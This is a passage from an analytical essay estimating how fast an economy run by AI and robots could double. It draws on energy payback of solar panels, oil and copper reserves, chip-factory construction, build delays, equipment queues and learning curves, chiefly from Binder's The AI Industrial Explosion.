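At this rate, no electricity is left for anything else. If the industry grows more slowly, it uses a share of its own output equal to the growth rate times the payback time. Solar capacity grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2014 to 2024, a continuous rate of 0.24. With a payback time of one year, that growth takes energy equal to about a quarter of the panels' output. Doubling every year would take 69 per cent of output.

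Current solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, depending on location (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*). The report's October 2025 edition gave 1.1 years for northern Europe and 0.9 for the south (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025). This payback time has fallen partly because manufacturers cut their silicon use from about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024.

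The payback time also depends on how researchers count the energy. Many studies credit a solar panel with the energy in the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. The fuel contains more energy than the electricity, so this method gives a shorter payback time. It makes little sense for an economy that has stopped burning fuel. The fourth part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts only the electricity delivered. It uses the input-output tables to trace the electricity needed at every stage of production, and calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for an economy that runs on solar power.

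That limits growth to 0.64 a year even if everything except energy is free. No other industry in the study is nearly as restrictive. Steelmaking, for example, takes 0.05 years to produce enough steel to replace its own capital and supplies. When Binder includes the costs of all the other industries, the solar economy can grow at 0.48 a year, or double in about 17 months. The same economy with today's fuels could grow at 1.15 a year and double in about seven months. Both figures leave out build delays and equipment that exists only for human workers. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then be the main limits.

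### Panels built to last one year

Physics doesn't require a solar panel to take a year or more to generate the energy used to make it. According to Binder, most of a modern panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. If the number of panels doubled every few months, a panel that lasted one year would have plenty of time to generate the energy needed to make its replacement, and engineers could make it much lighter.

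Binder sketches a system of this kind, with a very thin layer to absorb sunlight, a protective film, batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into making the wires and other electrical equipment, so putting factories close to the panels would save a lot of it.

The ten days leave out the factories. Normally this makes little difference, because a factory that runs for decades spreads the energy of its own construction over a huge number of panels. But in an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average factory is only 1/*g* old, so each panel has to account for a much larger part of it. Adding up all the factories, Binder gets

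payback time = 10.4 + 154*g* days,

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so at the limit *g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1. This gives *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. With allowances for processing materials and building the factories, it becomes 16 days.

Nobody has built this system. It relies on tandem cells made with perovskites, a class of crystals that absorb light well, and companies have not yet deployed these cells at scale. Known reserves of the caesium and iodine they contain would run out at around 100 terawatts, after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

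The 16 days therefore deserve little weight as a forecast. But a much smaller improvement would still matter, because halving the payback time from 1.6 to 0.8 years would double the limit on growth to about 1.3 a year, and energy would no longer restrict the economy much more than other industries do.

### Oil and electrification

Today's economy avoids the long payback time of solar power by burning fuel already in the ground. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that could continue. People have extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's factories, roads and other capital.

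Making the capital stock four times as large means building three more of the same size. At 500 billion barrels each, they would take all 1,500 billion barrels that remain, so Binder concludes that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the reserves. Even this may be optimistic, because cars, planes and chemical plants would also use oil during the expansion. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each additional capital stock, so the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

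Other fossil fuels would last longer. The world has used only 16 per cent of its recoverable natural gas, and Binder expects geology to become a serious limit when the economy is eight to ten times its current size. Coal would last longer still, and factories can turn both coal and gas into liquid fuel. Climate is a stronger reason to stop than scarcity, since burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic.

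Electric motors need about a third as much energy as engines that burn fuel, so replacing all fossil fuels would raise electricity demand by only 42 per cent in Binder's model. But clean power plants cost more to build per unit of electricity. The table shows the maximum growth rate if a single source supplied the whole grid, with doubling times in brackets, assuming plants run day and night and there are no build delays. With fossil fuels, the rate is 0.79 per year, which is a doubling time of 0.9 years.

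| Power source | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, no batteries | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.68 (1.0 years) |
| Wind | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.65 (1.1 years) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (1.4 years) | 0.50 (1.4 years) |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 (1.9 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) |

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that an electrified economy would, at today's costs, double in closer to two years than one. This doubling time is consistent with solar power and batteries, but four hours of storage would not get a factory through the night. A grid powered only by solar would therefore need more batteries and grow more slowly, while a mixture of sources would need less storage.

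The study's two estimates for solar power also differ in how much solar slows growth. In the first part, solar without batteries reduces the growth rate by about a quarter, from 0.79 to 0.61. In the fourth part, solar reduces it by more than half, from 1.15 to 0.48, though that calculation doesn't mention batteries.

Either way, the previous section's doubling time of nine to fourteen months looks too short for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder's allowance for depletion and cleaner power lowers the annual growth rate at emergency intensity only from 0.79 to 0.70, but solar with batteries at 2030 costs lowers it to 0.45. The same build delays would lower it further, to about 0.40, which means doubling every 21 months.

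### Power for data centres

Machine workers would not need much electricity if Binder's central assumptions are right. A server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers, while a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and replaces four. The robots and servers that replaced 100 million manual workers would draw about 34 gigawatts, about 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates. Industry would use far more than that to make steel, aluminium and other materials.

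Total power supply is less of a problem than getting enough power to a particular place on time. *The Rise of AI*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, argues that the United States could technically build gas wells, pipelines and power plants fast enough to keep up with data centres, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. It predicts that nuclear and solar power will meet more of the demand after 2030, but warns that their infrastructure takes far longer to build than data centres do.

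AI could speed up some of this work, such as engineering design and studies of how a new plant would affect the grid, and robots could build the lines and substations. Landowners, regulators and local residents would still have to agree. Utilities also have reason to be cautious, because their other customers may have to pay for a power plant built for a data centre that never opens.

Electricity is already a large industry, so it can't expand as quickly as one that starts near zero. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double the first time.

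### Copper

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to become a problem. Mined ore contained roughly 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now, so companies have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of metal. If the copper content halves, they will need to process twice as much rock, with roughly twice as much mining equipment. Smelting costs won't change, because mills first turn any ore into a concentrate that is about 30 per cent copper.

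Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in wires, pipes and machines. Doubling the capital stock would therefore take about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines this with data on known deposits to estimate how poor the ore would get:

| Size of the economy | All copper mined to date (million tonnes) | Grade of the next ore to be mined | Mining capital per tonne |
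|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | about 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice today's | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| Five times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because companies would have to mine another 7,200 million tonnes to reach it, and geologists estimate that the world has 5,000 to 6,000 million, including undiscovered deposits. Its grade of 0.15 per cent is also too low for conventional mills, which stop being practical at 0.2 per cent.

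A more severe limit may lie just below that. In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ore, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which a mill can separate by crushing the rock and floating the grains out. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought there was relatively little in between. For copper, this mineralogical barrier probably lies at around 0.1 per cent, and the energy needed per tonne is an estimated 100 to 1,000 times higher below it.

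An economy ten times today's size therefore could not use copper as freely as ours does. It could use aluminium instead, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust and has no such barrier. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable in most factories but would be awkward in a robot's finger.

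Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so using it in place of copper would avoid a shortage of ore but require more power. The extra demand is manageable. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. Replacing all of it with half its weight in aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity, going by Philipps and Warmuth's figures for 2024.

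Even without substitution, more expensive copper would hardly affect growth. Binder tested what would happen if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much capital, far more than the table suggests. The maximum growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.77, which added about a week to the doubling time. The same increase for oil and gas cut the rate to 0.41.

The effect is small because metal mining is a small industry. All mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output today. Its share of the supply chain for new machines and buildings is larger, at roughly 4 per cent, but most of the metal in these is steel. The richest iron ore contains only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so the capital needed per tonne would rise by at most 40 per cent if the economy grew tenfold.

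### Rarer metals and slow mines

Some metals that industry uses in small amounts, such as dysprosium, would become much more expensive. Dysprosium makes up 2 to 4 per cent of the strongest magnets when they have to work at high temperatures. Compact electric motors, including those in robots, rely on magnets of this family. Dysprosium occurs with other rare earth elements in fixed proportions, so getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted elements. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne sevenfold in an economy ten times as large. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

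A robot maker could probably afford to pay seven times as much for a few grams of dysprosium, but delays could be a bigger problem. Most dysprosium comes from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar, so a political dispute could interrupt the supply even if plenty remained in the ground.

Deep-sea mining shows that waiting for permission can delay production even when the metal is easy to reach. Lumps of metal-rich rock lie loose on the Pacific seabed, so collecting them requires no drilling or blasting. One area contains about 270 million tonnes of nickel, more than twice the reserves on land. But as of 2025, nobody was mining the lumps commercially, because the International Seabed Authority had not finished writing the rules.

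Binder's test covers the cost of poorer ore but not the time needed to open a mine. If new mines took many years to approve, metal prices could rise sharply during the first doublings, even though the long-run cost was modest.

### The chip-production loop

Unlike copper, the raw material for chips is plentiful, and nearly all the difficulty is in manufacturing. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The new chips run more AI systems, which direct more robots to build more factories. Forethought expects this to be the last and slowest of the three AI feedback loops it describes, but estimates that it could expand chip production about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

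Construction is only one reason a round of this loop is slow. A Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for a chip factory in the United States describes the main steps in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. An advanced factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Each machine weighs 180 tons, costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, such as those that grind the optics, and they would have to expand too.

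Once the machines are in place, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 might cause defects in step 350. No simulation captures all these interactions, so engineers run real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. One run can take months. On the most advanced processes, factories have needed one to two years to get this right. AI might analyse each run in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the next one.

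The engineer concludes that chip production would grow only 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two to three years, even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. Advanced chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18 per cent a year instead of 14, and would double in a little over four years instead of about 5.3.

The description of the obstacles is more convincing than the figure of 20 to 30 per cent, which the engineer calls a guess. The essay's argument that robots would add little applies only to running advanced factories, which already move and process wafers automatically and use people mostly for repairs. Semiconductor Digest reports that building a factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or about 15,000 to 20,000 people working for a year. The builders have to install some 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 connections each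 for power, gas, water and other supplies.

Construction times also differ too much between countries to be explained by physical limits such as how fast concrete sets. According to Semiconductor Digest, one very large factory in Taiwan took about 20 months to build, while factories in the United States take 38 months from design and permits to the first wafers. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* attributes part of the difference to a shortage of workers with experience building such factories. Robots with the relevant skills could remove that shortage. But even in East Asia, McKinsey puts the time from construction to volume production at 28 to 32 months, so experienced workers alone would not reduce it to a few months.

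### Would chips hold back the whole economy?

Binder argues that chips and robots wouldn't hold back growth, because the ones needed to automate production are only a small part of what the economy makes. If chip factories are slow to build, their owners can start more of them at once. Suppose a factory takes three years to build. For chip production to double every two years, the factories under construction must have about 1.8 times the capacity of those already running, or seven times for production to double every year. Building that much is very expensive for the chip industry, but an economy might be able to afford it if chips are a small part of its total costs.

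This answer works for an economy that has been growing fast for a while and already has many factories under construction. It doesn't help at the start, because factories begun on the first day would produce nothing for two or three years. An input's share of total cost is also a poor measure of how much the economy needs it, since robots can't work without chips even if chips make up little of the total cost.

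The input-output tables may also hide the problem. Binder's capital figures are averages for broad groups, so chip factories appear to need no more equipment per dollar of output than other electronics plants, even though chip-making is unusually capital-intensive. The tables don't show whether a single supplier can double its output. In part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder is more cautious, saying that the long supply chains behind chips and robots could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

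Recent growth in the supply of AI chips doesn't settle whether it could keep pace, either. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Capacity to make advanced chips is growing by only about 14 per cent a year, so most of the increase must have come from better chips and from AI taking a larger share of existing production. Once AI uses most of the advanced capacity, its share can't grow much more, and computing power can grow only as fast as new factories and better designs allow.

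A shortage of know-how could delay new factories further. Timothy B. Lee argues that chip plants depend on thousands of specialists with unwritten knowledge. This knowledge is especially important for raising yields. It matters less for copying a factory that already works, because the engineers know the right settings and would mainly have to check that the new machines behave like the old ones. Copying existing designs should therefore be quicker than also introducing a new generation of chips.

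I would expect chips to restrict the first few years of rapid growth more than copper or sunlight does.

Over a longer period, the outcome depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is one server per 130 workers, but the computing needed could plausibly be about a hundred times greater. At that upper end, a $425,000 server would replace only 1.3 workers, at about $330,000 each. All the private equipment and buildings in the United States come to about $170,000 per worker, so chips and data centres would then be the largest part of the capital stock, and the argument that they are too small to matter would fail.

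Running those servers would also take a lot of power. The machines that replaced 100 million manual workers would draw about 950 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the world's electricity, instead of 34. Better software would gradually reduce both burdens. The computing needed to train a model of GPT-2's ability has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the computing needed per worker fell at the same rate, a hundredfold excess would disappear in about five years.

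## How long the first doublings would take from today's economy

An economy that could double every year with the right mix of industries would not double in its first year, because today's mix mainly serves consumers and produces too little machinery and metal. Even if robots staffed every restaurant in the country, they would not be adding to the supply of machinery. Primary metals, such as raw steel and aluminium, make up 0.6 per cent of American output but would make up 6.7 per cent at the maximum growth rate, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

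Suppose an economy has 100 equal factories, 95 making consumer goods and 5 making factory equipment. Each equipment factory fits out one new factory a year, and every new factory also makes equipment. After a year there are 105 factories, and over the next four years the total rises to 115, 135, 175 and 255. The number of equipment factories doubles every year, but the whole economy takes more than four years to double.

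### The seed model

A simple model treats the automated part of the economy as a seed that grows inside the rest. Each year, investors put a fraction *f* of GDP into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and can grow at a rate *g* by itself. If *K* is the sector's capital and *Y* is the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant, then

yearly increase in *K* = *gK* + *fY*.

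Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (exp(*gt*) − 1),

where exp(*gt*) is the factor by which something grows in *t* years at rate *g*. Let capital be worth *v* years of output, so that producing *Y* a year takes *vY* of capital. Total output has doubled when *K* reaches *vY*, and solving for the time gives

years to the first doubling = ln(1 + *gv*/*f*) / *g*.

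This illustration uses *g* = 0.6 and *v* = 3, which is roughly the US figure. About 13 per cent of American GDP now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. That is a rough upper limit on *f*, since most of the rest is consumer goods and services that an automated sector couldn't use. Output doubles after about 4.5 years if *f* is 13 per cent, and after about 12.5 years if it is 0.1 per cent.

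Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore makes the wait less than three times as long. Outside money matters mostly at the beginning. After 1.2 years, the sector's own reinvestment is larger than what investors add, whatever the value of *f*. With *f* at 13 per cent, outside money pays for about 7 per cent of the sector's expansion by the time total output has doubled. Investing a tenth as much adds about 3.8 years to the wait, which is how long the sector takes to grow tenfold. The growth rate matters much more. If *g* were 0.3, the two waits would be 6.9 and 22.7 years.

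Edhan and Hellman study the same dependence on outside money, in their case workers' savings, and find that under fairly strong conditions it ends completely after a finite time.

Later doublings come faster because the fast-growing sector becomes a larger part of the total. With *f* at 13 per cent, the second doubling takes 1.8 years and the third 1.4, and doubling times then approach the sector's own 1.2 years. This is not self-sustaining acceleration, because *g* never changes.

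The illustrative values are not quite consistent. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so its capital can be worth at most 1.67 years of output, not the 3 assumed. With *v* at 1.67, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at the high rate of investment and 11.5 years at the low one.

### Binder's model of the transition

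The seed model assumes that investors can always buy what the automated sector needs. In reality, they might have the money for a thousand robot factories and find that nobody could supply the machine tools. Binder allowed for this by modelling the transition industry by industry, using a version of the 2017 tables with 71 sectors. (The detailed tables would have made the calculation impractically slow.)

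In the model, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build, and tries to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows. Consumption and foreign trade stay exactly as they are now. Machines can do every job from the first day, but production methods don't otherwise change.

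Industries grow at such different speeds that the model has no single date on which the economy doubles. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Energy is the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, partly because power plants need so much capital. Every other industry also uses energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single stand-in for the size of the economy. The table shows how many years it takes to reach multiples of today's level, if new plants start work immediately:

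| How hard plants run | Twice today's energy output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency: day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

At current operating hours, the first three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. At emergency intensity, they take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The third doubling is close to the fastest steady rate in the 71-sector tables, which would be a doubling every 1.3 years at current hours and every year at emergency intensity.

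Letting the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their components made energy output double at most a few months sooner, even with unrealistically little waste. Much of the existing capital makes things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories.

The model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Reaching 20 million in four years would be hard, since Denain and Rivière's fairly optimistic estimate was that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand.

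Binder also ran the model with build delays and with limits on saving. These are the years until energy output doubles at emergency intensity:

| Maximum share of output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With half-year delays and 50 per cent saving, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Binder summarises this as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. Saving more than about 70 per cent gains almost nothing, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

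### How build delays slow growth

A build delay is the time between committing materials to a factory or machine and getting output from it. Delays are fairly cheap today, since at an interest rate of 5 per cent, waiting two years adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a factory. In an economy that could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year without the delay, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time.

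Let *a* be the rate at which an economy would grow if new capital started work immediately. With a delay, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of an earlier and smaller economy. If growth is steady at a rate *g*, that economy was exp(−*g* × delay) times the size of today's. So

*g* = *a* × exp(−*g* × delay).

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay holds growth back more when the economy is growing faster. If *a* is 1 and the delay is half a year, *g* is about 0.70. At that rate, the economy was 70 per cent of its present size half a year ago and committed 70 per cent as much material to new factories as it does now.

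If engineers made factories twice as productive for their cost, raising *a* from 1 to 2, growth would rise by only about 60 per cent, to about 1.13, unless they also built the factories faster. With a two-year delay, the same improvement would raise growth from 0.43 to 0.60.

At the maximum rate of 0.79 a year for plants that run day and night, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year with a half-year delay, for a doubling time of 1.2 years. With a two-year delay, the growth rate is 0.37 and the doubling time is 1.9 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a more detailed version of the formula, with separate delays for buildings and equipment. Even with two years for buildings and half a year for equipment, it gives a growth rate of 0.46, for a doubling time of 1.5 years.

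The delay in the formula is shorter than the construction time because builders use materials throughout a project. Only the earliest materials, such as the steel in the foundations, sit idle for the whole build, and the last machine is idle for hardly any time. If the work is spread evenly, the average delay is half the construction time, so a half-year delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

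### How long building takes now

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build. The AI company xAI completed Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Both were exceptionally fast. Most factories take one to two years, and so do most data centres as large as Colossus.

Bigger projects often take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for sites that draw around a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear plant. The roughly 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

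Robots could shorten much of this. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slow construction of US chip factories partly to crews that usually don't work around the clock. For data centres, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. More workers, or robots working around the clock, could do most of that sooner.

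Some steps take a minimum amount of time no matter how many workers there are. Concrete has to harden, and the heat-resistant lining of a furnace has to cure. A silicon wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced chip factory.

Planning and permission can take longer than construction. Solar and wind projects usually take about a year to build, according to Argus Media. Thunder Said Energy's *Energy development times* puts the average time from first considering a project to full output at about four years for solar, six for wind and thirteen for nuclear, with mines and power lines often taking more than ten. The two sources may define a project differently, but the gap suggests that most of the time passes before construction starts.

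### Queues for equipment

The longest waits in 2026 are for electrical equipment. A large gas turbine takes more than five years from order to delivery, according to Bobby Noble, who manages gas-turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, in *5-year waits and rising costs*. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) reports, from a survey of manufacturers, that a large power transformer takes up to four years to obtain and cables take two to three. Both waits have almost doubled since 2021. As a result, a developer can finish the shell of an American data centre in 18 to 24 months but waits four years on average for power, as Lori Lovely reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026).

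A four-year wait for a transformer is mostly time in a queue. Making the transformer takes only about three months, and the steel is free for other uses until work starts. The queue would shrink if manufacturers expanded, so it would be a mistake to use four years as the build delay in the formula for steady growth.

Queues matter for the first doubling because they show where capacity is already short. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in August 2026 (Mark Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). The company plans to raise its output to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028 (Energy Central, *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*). Even at that rate, the backlog would take nearly five years to clear.

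Binder's model includes capacity shortages only at the level of 71 broad product groups, so spare capacity for packaging machines can make up for a shortage of turbines in the same group. A real packaging-machine factory cannot cast turbine blades. Noble warns that blades and their coatings require deep expertise, and that adding suppliers too quickly could reduce quality. The model therefore probably underestimates how long the first doubling would take, though builders could avoid the wait for turbines by choosing solar panels and batteries.

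### If automation and investment come gradually

Full automation is unlikely to happen all at once. The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* breaks down the work that a fast-growing automated economy would need. More than half of the tasks would disappear or could be done remotely. Another 6 per cent involve operating machines such as cranes, 8 per cent involve inspection and measurement, and 33 per cent require movement and skilled hands. Half of this manual work is in factories, which are the easiest places to automate. The other half, about a sixth of all the tasks, is outdoor work, maintenance and repair.

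That sixth is especially important early on because it includes much of the work of putting up buildings and installing equipment. If robots could run a factory several years before they could wire a substation, the speed of the first doubling would depend on the number of human construction crews available. Forethought also expects AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work.

Gradual automation could also shorten the transition if the economy started to shift towards machine-building before the last jobs were automated. Demand for data centres is already causing some of this shift. pv magazine (2026) reports that Hitachi Energy is investing more than $1 billion in American production, including a new plant due to open in 2028, in response to the transformer shortage. The planner in Binder's model would not have to build plants that already existed when full automation arrived.

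Investors may hesitate too. Binder's planner knows that the expansion will succeed, but real investors would be risking enormous sums on something that had never happened. Epoch AI expects them to spend in stages, perhaps increasing the investment tenfold, then waiting to see what it earns before deciding whether to continue. Each tenfold increase in computing also lengthens projects by about a year, because the company needs first a new data centre, then a power plant and eventually a new chip factory. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the spending trend suggests. Epoch AI adds that automation could shorten these projects.

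In the seed model, if investors put in only 0.1 per cent of GDP for two years and then switch to 13 per cent, the first doubling takes about 6.5 years instead of 4.5. This supports Binder's view that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, provided that investors eventually commit. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years could matter a great deal to people trying to prepare.

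Once investors committed, they would bid machinery and construction workers away from other buyers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, which would make the model's assumption of fixed consumption less realistic. A planner can guarantee everyone the same number of cars and houses as before, but in a market, robot companies would outbid some people for builders.

### Would this count as a slow takeoff?

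By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If energy output is a fair guide to total output, Binder's main path easily meets the test for slow takeoff. The first doubling takes 4.3 years, but growth is slowest at the start, so a four-year period starting a few months in would contain a full doubling. The next doubling takes more than two years. Even the fastest path in the first table meets the test, because energy output quadruples in 3.8 years and at that point still takes slightly more than a year to double.

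In the seed model, takeoff becomes fast by this test when *g* rises above about 1.1 a year, meaning the automated sector doubles in less than about seven and a half months. The fraction that investors put in barely affects this threshold. With *g* at 1.5 and *f* at 13 per cent, the first one-year doubling begins after 1.7 years, when total output is only 36 per cent above its starting level. Binder estimated a rate of 1 to 2 a year for an economy that has adapted its production methods to cheap labour, so a fast takeoff is possible even if technology does not improve.

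Energy output may also be a misleading guide to GDP. A growing automated economy would consist largely of heavy industry, which uses much more energy per dollar of output than shops and offices do. Electricity generation could therefore double well before GDP did, and the model's dates for energy would then be too early for GDP.

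## Whether each round of growth would be faster than the last

If robots only build more robots like themselves, each doubling takes as long as the last, because twice as many robots build twice as many new ones in the same time. The first few doublings from today's economy would still get shorter, but only until the economy had the right mix of industries. After that, a doubling can be quicker than the last only if machines become cheaper or quicker to make, or more productive.

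### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. A learning curve records how much the cost falls each time total production to date doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it collected figures from other industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
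| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |

ARK Invest doesn't publish the data behind its figure. The farming figure is based on research spending instead of goods produced, on the reasoning that twice as many robots would come with twice as much research on them. Forethought concludes that the cost of robots would probably halve after one to five doublings. Todd reported a 20 per cent fall per doubling for solar energy, which is equivalent to halving about every three doublings.

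If machines become twice as easy to make, the existing stock can build twice as many in a year, so the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times as long as the one before. The first four take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.794) = about 4.8 years.

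The table shows the same calculation for other learning curves.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Each doubling, relative to the last | First ten doublings | The eleventh | The whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 1 | 10 years | 1 year | Never ends |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 6 months | 14.9 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 3 months | 7.7 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks | 4.8 years |
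| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 9 hours | 2.0 years |

Learning makes less difference at the start. After three years, output would have grown 8-fold with no learning, about 12-fold if costs halved every five doublings, and about 18-fold if they halved every three.

### Why no economy could finish the series

An economy that completed the series would become infinitely large on a particular date, which is impossible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that simple models of AI progress also go to infinity, although real technology can't. On Earth, limits on energy would probably stop the series first. Forethought thinks world energy use could grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Producing much more energy than the planet receives from the sun would make it too hot to live on.

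That leaves room for 10 to 13 doublings if energy use grows as fast as output. The last doubling would take three to seven weeks on the three-doubling curve and ten to fifteen weeks on the five-doubling curve.

Forethought's own estimate is much more dramatic. When it was written, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as the human body and used 100 watts each. Production would have to grow a billionfold to reach that number, which takes 30 doublings instead of 13. Extrapolating the learning curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive one.

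No process could assemble a robot in under a second, let alone build the factory that made it. The calculation reaches such a short time because it starts with almost no humanoids, whereas the steelworks and power stations needed to produce them already exist in large numbers. Forethought acknowledges this and warns that any kind of equipment with a worse learning curve could slow the growth of the rest.

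The two-industry economy from the section on self-reproduction grew at 59 per cent a year, with robots making up about a tenth of its capital. If robots cost half as much and nothing else changed, growth would rise to 63 per cent. Even free robots would raise it only to 67 per cent. Growth would double only if everything the economy copies got cheaper, including furnaces and transformers.

Costs also fall slowly in old industries, because they have already produced so much. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and now mine about 23 million a year. Even if yearly output doubled every year, cumulative production would take about 4.7 years to double. By then yearly output would have grown 25-fold, but a copper industry on the three-doubling curve would have cut its costs by only about a fifth.

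Costs can fall without build times falling. If factories take half a year to come into use, making them 16 times as productive per dollar raises the growth rate from 0.7 to only about 3.2 per year.

### Saving labour and saving capital

Learning curves measure costs in money, including wages. A manufacturer that replaces ten workers with a machine moves down the curve, but an economy with nearly free labour would save little in wages by making the same change and would still have to build the machine.

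Binder finds that the American economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, the measure that matters for a machine economy, has more than halved since 1947. Removing offices and other capital that exists only for human workers doesn't change the result. This suggests a serious problem for the argument that experience would make each round of growth faster, since the rate fell despite decades of experience.

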